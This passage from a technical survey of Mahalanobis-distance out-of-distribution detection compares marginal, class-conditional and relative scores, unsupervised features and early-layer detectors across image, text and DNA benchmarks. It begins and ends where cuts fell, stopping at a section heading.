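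Part of that advantage comes from having eight chances. On the ResNet-18s, the predictor's shortlists beat random ones of the same size. On 47 ImageNet networks, the average shortfall was 1.05 for the predictor's shortlists and 1.25 for random ones, but this difference could be due to chance. On fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did better, with a shortfall of 2.08 against 3.01. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that the associations they found may not be causal, and suggest training networks with controlled degrees of collapse to see whether the best detectors change as predicted.

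## What class labels add

Most of the Mahalanobis detectors described so far need class labels for fitting. An engineer without labels can fit a single Gaussian to the same features instead. On one standard test this does not lower AUROC, but on another AUROC falls from 75% to 53%.

### Marginal and relative scores

Let μ₀ be the mean of all the training vectors and T their covariance around it. The marginal Mahalanobis score, which Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed in 2020, is

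S_marg(x) = (h(x) − μ₀)ᵀ T⁻¹ (h(x) − μ₀).

A year later, Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting it from the class-conditional score. The result is the relative Mahalanobis score:

S_rel(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) − S_marg(x).

Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, this is the log of the ratio between the density at h(x) under the overall Gaussian and the density under the nearest class's Gaussian. An input scores high when no class fits it much better than the overall Gaussian does. The squared distance of training vectors averages D both from their own class means and from μ₀, so ID scores are close to zero on average, however many features there are.

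The two covariance matrices are related. For an image of class k, h − μ₀ is the sum of h − μₖ and μₖ − μ₀. If we multiply this sum by its own transpose and average over the training set, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class. That leaves

T = Σ + B,

where B is the average of (μₖ − μ₀)(μₖ − μ₀)ᵀ over all training images. Total covariance is therefore within-class covariance plus between-class covariance.

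The means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 independent directions. If we rescale the features so that Σ is the identity matrix, B is zero in every other direction. Both distances then contain the same terms in those directions, and these terms cancel in the relative score. With ten classes and 512 features, the relative score depends on only nine directions. The Gaussian classifier's logits depend on the same nine, so the relative score can respond only to novelty that changes those logits.

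The marginal score reduces the weight of the nine directions that separate the classes and keeps the other 503 at full weight. In a direction where the between-class variance is b times the within-class variance, it divides the squared deviation by (1 + b) times the within-class variance. A good classifier places its class means far apart relative to the spread within each class, which makes b large, so the nine directions contribute almost nothing to the marginal score.

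### The two-class example again

The earlier example had class means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and within-class variances of 1 and 0.04. The overall mean is (0, 0). The between-class variance is 9 along the first feature and zero along the second, so the total variances are 10 and 0.04.

| Point | Class-conditional | Marginal | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B (3, 1) | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
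| C (2, 0.2) | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

No training vector is likely to be near A, but the marginal score misses it because A lies exactly at the overall mean. The score flags B, which is five standard deviations from the mean on the second feature. The classes have the same mean on that feature, so leaving out the labels doesn't change the distance along it.

B's 25 from the second feature appears in both distances, so it cancels in the relative score. This leaves B with a score of −0.9, the same as a point exactly at the second class mean and lower than that of C, an ordinary member of the class. A keeps its full score of 9, which only about one in 8,000 members of the classes reach.

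The class-conditional score detects both points, but this example has only two features. With hundreds of features, random variation in the rest of the sum can hide either kind of novelty.

### House numbers and a CIFAR-10 classifier

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the novel data. The class-conditional and marginal scores both had an AUROC of 93.92%, so using class labels did not improve detection.

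To find out which directions mattered, they defined a partial Mahalanobis score, which sums yᵢ²/λᵢ over a chosen subset of the eigenvectors. Leaving out the nine eigenvectors with the largest variance gave 94.05% for the class-conditional version and 93.94% for the marginal one. Using only those nine gave 88.09% for the class-conditional version, slightly less than Euclidean distance.

They then trained a simple classifier on the principal components of the features, without subtracting the class means. The first nine components gave an accuracy of 94.1%, as high as all 512, while components 10 to 512 gave 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The marginal score uses these components, so the detection result to compare is its 93.94%. Directions that are almost useless for telling classes such as frogs and trucks apart are enough to detect house numbers as well as the full score does, which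 means that most house numbers are novel in the same way as B.

The two scores also performed almost equally with the input step and layer sum that Lee and colleagues added in 2018. In 18 tests, each tuned on images from the novel dataset, the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 points. They differed much more when the tuning images came from another novel dataset:

| Network | Tuned on | Tested on | With labels | Without labels |
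| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | LSUN | SVHN | 97.9 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | SVHN | LSUN | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | SVHN | LSUN | 43.4 | 76.7 |

Class labels improved detection with the DenseNet, but with the ResNet they lowered AUROC to below chance. The layer weights probably cause much of this, because a logistic regression fitted them to one kind of novel image and they may not suit another. These rows therefore probably don't isolate the effect of labels.

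The advantage of labels is easier to explain on images altered by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to move an image across a class boundary. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the class-conditional version had an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 73.5% for the marginal version. An image just across a boundary is positioned like A, where the marginal score is weak. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, when both versions were tuned on a different attack, the marginal version did better, with 86.2% against 80.6%.

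The marginal score largely leaves out the information the classifier uses, so Kamoi and Kobayashi combined it with ODIN, which relies on the softmax output. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tuned on SVHN and tested on TinyImageNet (a set of small ImageNet pictures), the AUROC was 90.3% for ODIN, 92.9% for the marginal score, and 98.8% for the combination. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, adding ODIN to the marginal score lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

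Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, found that class means made detection worse. They compared a single-mean score with a class-centred one on several image classifiers and on a network that tags words by part of speech. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.14 lower on average for the class-centred score. On a classifier of clothing images, that score failed completely to detect random noise. But they chose the nearest class by Euclidean instead of Mahalanobis distance, and for images they used convolutional features, so the result may not hold for the standard score on penultimate-layer features.

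Distance to Modelled Embedding, which did best on average in their experiments, also uses no labels. It keeps the directions that account for 99% of the training variance and measures how much of a new vector lies outside them. Like Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial score, it relies on directions in which the training data hardly vary.

### CIFAR-10 images and a CIFAR-100 classifier

Ren and colleagues found nearly the opposite on near-OOD tests. They trained a Wide ResNet on each CIFAR dataset and used the other as novel data. Their third test was on DNA, with fragments from ten classes of bacteria as ID data and fragments from 60 other classes as novel. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

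| ID data against novel data | Marginal | Class-conditional | Relative | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 52.9 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Bacterial DNA | – | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, using class labels raised the AUROC by 22 points from near chance, and subtracting the marginal score added another six. The resulting relative score stays within 2.5 points of softmax confidence in every row. This is unsurprising because, with fewer classes than features, it can change only when the Gaussian classifier's logits change.

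Ren and colleagues plotted the contribution of each eigenvector. Along the 120 with the largest eigenvalues, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms on average than CIFAR-100 images. Along the others, the averages were about the same, so those directions added noise to the sum but didn't help separate the two datasets. When they kept only the top eigenvectors, AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 of them, and removing the top ones made detection worse. Both 120 and 76 are roughly in the region of 99, the largest number of independent directions in which 100 class means can differ, although the eigenvectors of Σ don't necessarily align with those directions.

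They also reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 on the first feature and identical means on all the others. Novel points are centred on −3 and 3 on the first feature. A typical novel point is eight standard deviations from its nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its score. But the terms from the other 1,023 features have a combined standard deviation of about 45, so the scores of novel and known points overlap. The class-conditional score had an AUROC of 83.13%, close to what a shift of 64 and a standard deviation of 45 predict. The relative score, which removes the 1,023 noisy terms, reached 100%.

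In the simulation, the novelty lies in the one direction that separates the classes, which is the only direction where the relative score can detect it. If the novel points were instead eight standard deviations out on any other feature, the class-conditional score would do about as well as before, but the relative score would do no better than chance.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The relative score helped most on pretrained networks that had not been adapted to the ID data. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer and BERT, a language model, before and after fine-tuning. For the DNA test they used a BERT-style model pretrained on DNA. The CLINC test is again on chatbot requests. AUROCs are in per cent:

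| Network and test | Pretrained, class-conditional | Pretrained, relative | Fine-tuned, class-conditional | Fine-tuned, relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| BERT, CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| BERT, bacterial DNA | 48.5 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 72.0 |

A pretrained network represents many things that are irrelevant to a particular set of classes, such as the style of a sentence, and the class-conditional score counts all of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes much of this variation or makes it useful for separating the classes. The relative score then has little left to correct, and it did slightly worse in three of the four rows.

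DNA was the exception. As a convolutional network learned the ten classes, the AUROC of the class-conditional score rose to 66.2% after 50,000 steps and then fell to 53.1% by step 500,000, even though test accuracy improved from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative score rose with accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the class-conditional AUROC also declined, but it peaked early in fine-tuning at 77.5%, above the relative score's final 72.0%. Stopping at that peak would have given better detection, but an engineer would need examples of novel DNA to know when to stop, and the classifier would be less accurate.

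### Far-OOD, near-OOD and the choice of network

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their test data. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in layout, colour and texture, and probably produce unusual values along many directions in feature space where CIFAR-10 images barely vary. A detector can find these images without knowing the boundaries between classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ almost only in the objects they show, so the difference is more likely to appear along the directions a classifier uses to tell objects apart.

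This explanation fits the extremes better than the cases in between. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is also a near-OOD test, but the marginal score was less than five points behind the class-conditional score.

The network also affects which eigenvectors are useful. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) examined CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 one eigenvector at a time and found that those with the largest eigenvalues were the least useful for separating the two datasets. Ren and colleagues had found them the most useful when the datasets' roles were reversed. SSD trains its network without labels, so there is no particular reason to expect the differences between classes to lie in the directions of largest variance.

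*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* runs a broader check on a range of pretrained transformers, with ImageNet as the ID data. For each eigenvector, it subtracts the average term for ID images from the average term for novel images. It then recomputes FPR95 as it adds directions step by step, starting with either the largest-variance or the smallest-variance directions.

Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few large-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, did best mainly with small-variance directions. One version of the BEiTv2 transformer had larger gaps between the averages than another along many directions, but its FPR95 was no better. As in Ren and colleagues' simulation, detection depends on the size of the gap relative to the random variation around it.

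The same study supports Ren and colleagues on fine-tuning. On NINCO, the relative score gained most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and some of these matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. Across 12 fine-tuned transformers and five novel datasets, the class-conditional and relative scores both had a mean FPR95 of 37.2%. The relative score was better on seven networks and worse on five, by at most 2.7 points either way. Most of these networks have 768 features, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the class means can differ in every direction and no term has to cancel completely. This may partly explain why the two scores perform so similarly there.

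### Features that have never seen a label

Fitting the marginal score requires no labels, but Kamoi and Kobayashi computed it on features from a classifier trained with labels. That training had already shaped the features, including the small-variance directions that the score relies on. Their experiments therefore show that a detector fitted without labels can work when its features come from a classifier trained with them.

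Sehwag and colleagues used no labels in either step. They trained a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, normalised its features and grouped them into clusters with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. Each cluster has its own mean and covariance, and an input's novelty score is its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster.

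More clusters helped with features from the first three blocks of the network. The last block gave the best results, and there a single cluster worked best, so SSD's final detector is a marginal score on normalised features. This may be because the last block produces 2,048 features, and dividing 50,000 images into ten clusters with k-means leaves only about 5,000 samples for estimating each covariance matrix. As the earlier section on covariance showed, such estimates are poor. The experiment did not test clusters with a shared covariance, so it does not rule out clustering as a substitute for labels.

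SSD, which trains without labels, had an AUROC of 99.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 90.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. A network trained with labels for the same length of time, and also using a Mahalanobis detector, had the same AUROCs. Over 23 pairs of datasets, the label-free features did better on 15, worse on 5 and equally well on 3. Their biggest failure was on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of novel photographs for ImageNet classifiers, where they scored 45.2% and the features trained with labels scored 75.5%.

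CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was again the hard case, and here Sehwag and colleagues brought in labels in several ways:

| Use of labels | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis score | 55.3% |
| No labels at all (SSD) | 69.6% |
| Labels in the contrastive training, score without labels | 72.1% |
| The same features with a softmax classifier on top | 78.3% |

In the third row, labels determined which images the network was trained to pull together. Sehwag and colleagues kept the cluster-based score for these features because it did better than fitting with labels. The ordinary classifier's 55.3% is close to the 52.9% that Ren and colleagues measured for the marginal score on a different network, so training with labels does not help much if the detector then gives little weight to the class directions.

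Examples of the novel classes helped more than ID labels on this test. Sehwag and colleagues used five images from each CIFAR-10 class to fit a second Gaussian to the novel data, then subtracted the distance to it, much as the relative score subtracts the distance to the overall mean. This raised AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%. The resulting detector is tailored to those ten classes, as with any tuning on known novel inputs.

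A network trained without labels can also learn from more images. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images. When Sehwag and colleagues added 10,000 unlabelled ones, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 94.7% to 99.4%.

Labels cannot help the detector when all the normal data belong to one class, because the overall mean is then also the class mean. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, studied this case on MNIST, treating one digit at a time as normal. They trained an autoencoder on that digit and scored each image by adding its reconstruction error to the Mahalanobis distance of its code from the mean code, after dividing each quantity by its standard deviation on held-out normal images.

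They added the Mahalanobis distance because an autoencoder can reconstruct some digits it has never seen. If it learns to reconstruct any point along a curve, a novel digit may lie on that curve but far from the training images. The digit then has a low reconstruction error but a high Mahalanobis distance.

Adding Mahalanobis distance to reconstruction error lowered FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. With 8 as the normal digit, reconstruction error alone missed 99.8% of novel images and the combination missed 62.5%. With 5 as the normal digit, the combination raised FPR95 from 27.2% to 65.6%. That autoencoder's code had only two numbers, perhaps too few for the distance to be informative. Very long codes also caused problems. With 0 as the normal digit and a code of 798 numbers, the combination raised FPR95 from 50.0% to 72.6%.

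### One boundary per class

A one-class SVM can use labels if the engineer fits a separate one to each class and flags an input only when all of them reject it. The novelty score is then the smallest ρₖ − gₖ(x) over the classes, where ρₖ is the threshold for class k and gₖ(x) is the input's weighted similarity to that class. This also saves computation on CIFAR-10, because ten similarity matrices of 5,000 by 5,000 entries have a tenth as many entries in total as one matrix for all 50,000 images. The combined detector still flags at most a share ν of the training images, because each class's SVM rejects at most that share of its own images and another SVM may accept some of those.

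The effect of fitting a separate SVM to each class depends on the kernel width. With a narrow kernel, a single SVM already follows the separate clusters, so labels add little. With a wide kernel, a single SVM accepts inputs in one large ball, while separate SVMs accept one ball per class and exclude much of the empty space between classes.

In the two-class example, fitting a wide-kernel SVM to each class would rank points by Euclidean distance from the nearest class centre. A is 3 units away, B is 1 and C is 1.02. Labels therefore let the SVMs detect A, but B still looks like an ordinary member of its class. To detect B, the engineer must also rescale the features, for example by the within-class covariance. With that rescaling, the SVMs give nearly the same ranking as the class-conditional Mahalanobis score if the classes have similar spreads and ν is close to 1.

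If each class has its own SVM with its own γ, a difference of 0.1 between similarity and threshold can mean something different for each class. Converting each SVM's score into a percentile of the scores of that class's held-out images would make the scores comparable, though the percentiles would be rough with few held-out images.

Lee, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, built the idea of one boundary per class into the training of a network. Their method, Deep-MCDD, extends Deep SVDD from one ball to one for each class. In the version they recommend, each class is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σₖ in every direction. With f(x) for the network's output and d for its number of dimensions, the distance to class k is

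Dₖ(x) = ‖f(x) − μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) + d ln σₖ.

Training reduces each image's distance to its own class. It also uses a softmax over the negative distances to make that distance smaller than the distances to the other classes. The softmax term helps prevent the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD, where the network gives every image the same output, because such a network cannot classify. The novelty score is the smallest distance Dₖ(x) to any class k.

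On four tabular datasets, Deep-MCDD detected novel classes much better than Deep SVDD. However, Deep-MCDD uses labels both to learn the features and to score new inputs, and Deep SVDD uses them for neither, so the improvement can't be attributed to separate boundaries alone. On images, Deep-MCDD had a higher AUROC than a class-conditional Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network in 16 of 18 tests. The largest gain, from 67.5% to 85.0%, was with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN. Both exceptions were tests of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which Kamoi and Kobayashi found no benefit from labels.

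One of the tabular datasets shows how different two novel classes can be even when they come from the same source. DriveDiagnosis has 48 measurements for each example and 11 classes, and Lee, Yu and Yu left out each class in turn:

| Class left out | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 94.0% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

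The classifier was more confident about examples of classes 9 and 10 than about nearly all ID examples, as it was about B in the two-class example. Class 4, like A in that example, was easier to detect from low confidence. An engineer who knew only the ten remaining classes could not have predicted which kind of novelty would appear.

### Using the distances to every class

MahaVar, the detector by Kim and Yoon described earlier, combines the class-conditional score with the variance of the distances across classes:

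S(x) = minₖ dₖ²(x) − α Varₖ[dₖ²(x)],

where the features are L2-normalised and α sets the weight of the variance. It needs labels, because without them there is only one distance.

Kim and Yoon justify the extra term with neural collapse. In the ideal case, all K class means are the same distance r apart and every ID image lies exactly at its own class mean. Such an image has one squared distance of 0 and K − 1 squared distances of r², and their variance is (K − 1)r⁴/K². An input at the same distance from every mean has a variance of zero. For real images, Kim and Yoon prove that the squared distances have a higher variance for ID images than for a novel input if the ID images lie close enough to their class means and the novel input's direction differs enough from that of every class mean.

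Equal spacing requires at least K − 1 features. On ImageNet, the term raised AUROC by 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and for a Swin-B transformer with 1,024, but by only 0.3 points for a ViT-B with 768. Across the three networks, average AUROC rose from 87.8% to 88.6% and average FPR95 fell from 47.4% to 44.7%. Without normalisation, AUROC rose much more, from 80.2% to 86.8%, so normalisation and the term seem to correct some of the same errors.

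The variance is of little use by itself, with an AUROC of 59.9%. Unlike the relative score, MahaVar adds classification information without removing the small-variance directions that help detect inputs such as house numbers. On ImageNet, it gained 1.5 points on SSB-hard and 1.4 on NINCO, both near-OOD sets, but nothing on Texture, a far-OOD set of surface patterns.

The score has an extra setting, α, which Kim and Yoon chose for each ImageNet network using novel validation images from OpenImage-O, a collection that also supplied one of the five test sets. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, and at 0.2 the ResNet-50's validation AUROC fell from 92.8% to 89.3%. They also tried a ratio-based version that needs no α. On the ResNet-50 it reached 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for the tuned score.

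## Penultimate layer or earlier layers

Most of the detectors so far use a single vector, the output of the penultimate or last hidden layer. Classification training shapes that layer most directly, so a difference between novel and ID inputs that is visible in earlier layers may be lost there.

### What classification training discards

A classifier's loss depends only on its logits, so it doesn't penalize the network for discarding information that doesn't help to predict the label. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2020) gives a small example. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from rare errors. The best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) has a marginal Mahalanobis score of about a million on the raw pair, but if the network's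 features retain only x₁, its score is 1, which is typical of ordinary inputs.

Whether that is a failure depends on what x₂ measures, which we can't tell from the training data. Such an extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but ignoring it is correct if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call it feature collapse when a network gives novel inputs the same features as ID inputs. No detector fitted afterwards can tell such inputs apart. A ReLU unit shows how it happens. If the unit receives −1 for every frog and −50 for an apple, it outputs zero for both.

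Mahalanobis distance can still detect a difference that a layer shrinks but does not remove. Suppose a layer multiplies the second feature of the earlier two-class example by 0.001 for every input. The variance shrinks along with the deviation, so point B keeps its Mahalanobis score of 25. However, adding a ridge of 10⁻⁵ to the covariance reduces that score to about 0.1. An RBF kernel on unscaled features would also miss the difference.

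Each layer computes its output from the one before, so an ideal detector could do at least as well on the full output of an earlier layer as on a later one. Real detectors often do worse on early layers because these layers produce far more numbers, their classes overlap, and much of their variation comes from things like lighting and position. Averaging each channel over the image, as in the 2018 layer sum, also discards information.

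Changing the training can reduce feature collapse, but the detector is then no longer post-hoc. Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise networks whose output changes too little or too much when the input changes. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, accounted for most of the benefit of such schemes, while training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information did not always help, since forcing a network trained on MNIST digits to encode colour worsened its results on coloured digits.

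### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a related pattern in the features of training images. They trained three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets and continued well after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four things happened together:

- The features of each class contracted towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance Σ approached zero.
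- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With K classes the cosine between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The rows of the final weight matrix lined up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision approached a simple choice of the nearest class mean.

Neural collapse differs from feature collapse. It describes training images and doesn't specify where novel inputs go, so it could either help or harm detection. If the spread within classes falls to a tenth while a novel input's deviation falls only to a half, the input's squared Mahalanobis distance grows 25-fold. If the deviation instead falls to a hundredth, the squared distance shrinks 100-fold.

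*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds a post-hoc detector on the observation that ID features form clusters and OOD features deviate from them. MahaVar relies on similar geometry. Two other papers describe problems with this compression of features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an especially severe loss of rank, meaning that features vary in very few directions, when a network trains on a single domain. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression makes detectors insensitive to simple geometric structures.

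The gap between training and test images is another problem for the Mahalanobis score. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found such a gap with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects the false-alarm rate, but the covariance matrix may still give the wrong relative weights to different directions.

The broadest evidence that neural collapse helps detection comes from *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025). Across the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse correlated with better detection, with a coefficient of 0.77. But deeper layers are usually more collapsed, so this correlation can't separate the effect of collapse from the effect of depth.

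Harun and colleagues' other experiments show a less consistent link between collapse and detection. When they added two fixed layers designed to induce collapse, FPR95 on the VGG17 fell from 94.9% to 65.1%. With only one such layer, the features were slightly more collapsed, yet FPR95 was 87.4%. On a small vision transformer, the full method improved FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though collapse became slightly weaker. They also used the energy score, which depends only on the logits. Collapse could well help such a score and still hurt a Mahalanobis score, which also uses feature directions that don't affect the logits.

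### A one-class SVM on an early layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that features that are good for separating frogs from trucks may not be good for separating known inputs from novel ones. They fitted a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel and ν = 0.001 to each layer in turn. For convolutional layers, they gave the SVM the average absolute value of each channel, because it works better with fewer dimensions.

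The chosen layer was the one whose SVM had the lowest error on the in-distribution (ID) test set and one novel dataset, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The novel dataset was Fashion-MNIST for a digit classifier and TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks. The SVMs were trained without any novel images.

The best layer was the second convolutional layer for the digit classifier and for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and the first pooling layer for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100. For a 44-layer ResNet, the best layer was the thirteenth residual layer on CIFAR-10 and the ninth on CIFAR-100. A ResNet of that size has 21 residual blocks, so if each counts as one layer, its "early" layers are near the middle of the network.

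The AUROCs below, in per cent, are for the SVM on unmodified input images. ODIN and the Mahalanobis score were both computed on modified images, and the size of ODIN's modification was tuned on novel images.

| Network and novel data | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Early-layer SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, TinyImageNet | 87.7 | 95.2 | 73.8 | 98.3 |
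| CIFAR-10 ResNet, SVHN | 93.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 74.0 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet, TinyImageNet | 75.1 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet, SVHN | 78.6 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

The SVM also detected random noise perfectly. Softmax confidence for the CIFAR-100 VGG-16 had an AUROC of 8.1% on uniform noise, so the classifier was more confident about noise than about most real images.

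These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of depth. Abdelzad and colleagues describe the competing Mahalanobis score as computed on the logits layer, so the comparison changes both the detector and the layer, and it omits the usual penultimate-layer score. They also used TinyImageNet both to select layers and to test the detector. However, the thirteenth layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet was best whichever of four novel sets they used to choose it.

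The more serious limit is the choice of test data. TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN are photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking can leave traces in fine texture that an early layer would detect. The study does not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where texture does little to distinguish the two datasets.

### Squares, rings and pacemakers

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested whether one early layer is best for detecting every kind of novel input, which would let an engineer choose the layer once. Using chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, they computed a class-conditional Mahalanobis score, with a separate covariance for each class, after every operation in the network.

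The first experiments used artificial artefacts. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish X-rays showing an enlarged heart from those showing a collapsed lung, and the novel images were held-out X-rays with a grey square pasted at a random position. Larger squares were easier to detect. The score worked best on features from earlier layers and poorly on those from the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Tuning a weighted sum of the layers' scores for one artefact made detection of the other worse.

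For a more realistic test, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand and trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs in patients without implanted or attached devices. Scans with pacemakers were the novel data. In another test they trained on men only and treated women's scans as novel. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Mahalanobis score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG-16 | Unseen sex, ResNet-18 | Unseen sex, VGG-16 |
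| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Sum over layers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Sum without last hidden layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

The last row is an upper bound, because finding the best layer required the novel scans. The row above it does not involve choosing a layer, and its results are still 11 to 15 points better than those of the last hidden layer. Dropping the last hidden layer from the sum improved the results in all four columns.

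However, the useful layers were still late in the network, but not last. When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided each network into four parts and summed the scores within each, the deepest part of the ResNet was best for detecting pacemakers and the third part was best for detecting the unseen sex. In the VGG-16, the deepest part was best for both. One plausible reason the last layer did worse is that the classifier only had to separate two classes, which requires very little information at the end of the network.

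They suggest running one detector on each part and flagging an image if any detector flags it. On pacemakers and unseen sex together, this gave a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on ID and novel images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a tuned weighted sum. They searched for the four thresholds on the same two tasks, so this too is a best-case result. False alarms can also add up, so four detectors that each flag 5% of ID images could together flag up to 20%. Setting each to 1.25% keeps the total at or below 5% but misses more novel images.

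### Centre loss and multi-scale features

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) studied compactness and depth in the same system. Centre loss is an extra training term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class, much as neural collapse does. Ray expected centre loss to improve detection but concluded that it makes detection worse.

Ray used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network concatenated 128 channel averages from its second stage with 512 from its fourth, and a trained layer compressed these 640 values to 512 features. Ray L2-normalised the features and fitted the usual class means and tied covariance. A second, small network then combined the Mahalanobis score with the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the spread of the softmax probabilities. Ray trained this second network on ID images, noise and 5,000 SVHN images not in the SVHN test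 data.

The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Version | SVHN | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages, centre loss | 91.6 | 89.6 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Both stages, no centre loss | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| Fourth stage only, centre loss | 89.9 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 |
| Both stages, centre loss, no SVHN in training | 92.2 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 93.8 |

Removing centre loss raised mean AUROC by 1.2 points, and including the second stage raised it by 1.0, but each row comes from one training run. When Ray repeated the first version with five random seeds, its mean AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as either effect. Ray did not repeat the version without centre loss.

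The results for each dataset are more informative than the averages. The second stage helped on SVHN and noise but made no real difference on CIFAR-100 classes. This is consistent with early features registering texture, although one run can't establish that. In the last row, leaving SVHN images out of training raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 91.6% to 92.2%, although Ray describes training on them as important for this.

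Ray's best version also beat a plain Mahalanobis score by 27 points on average, but that baseline was unusually weak. It reached 60.7% on SVHN, while Kamoi and Kobayashi's reached 93.9%. Ray's standard classifier was also only 87.1% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the network used in the best version. The margin is therefore poor evidence that multi-scale features help. A fair test would run the same Mahalanobis score on one network with and without the earlier stage, over several seeds.

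### The case for the last hidden layer

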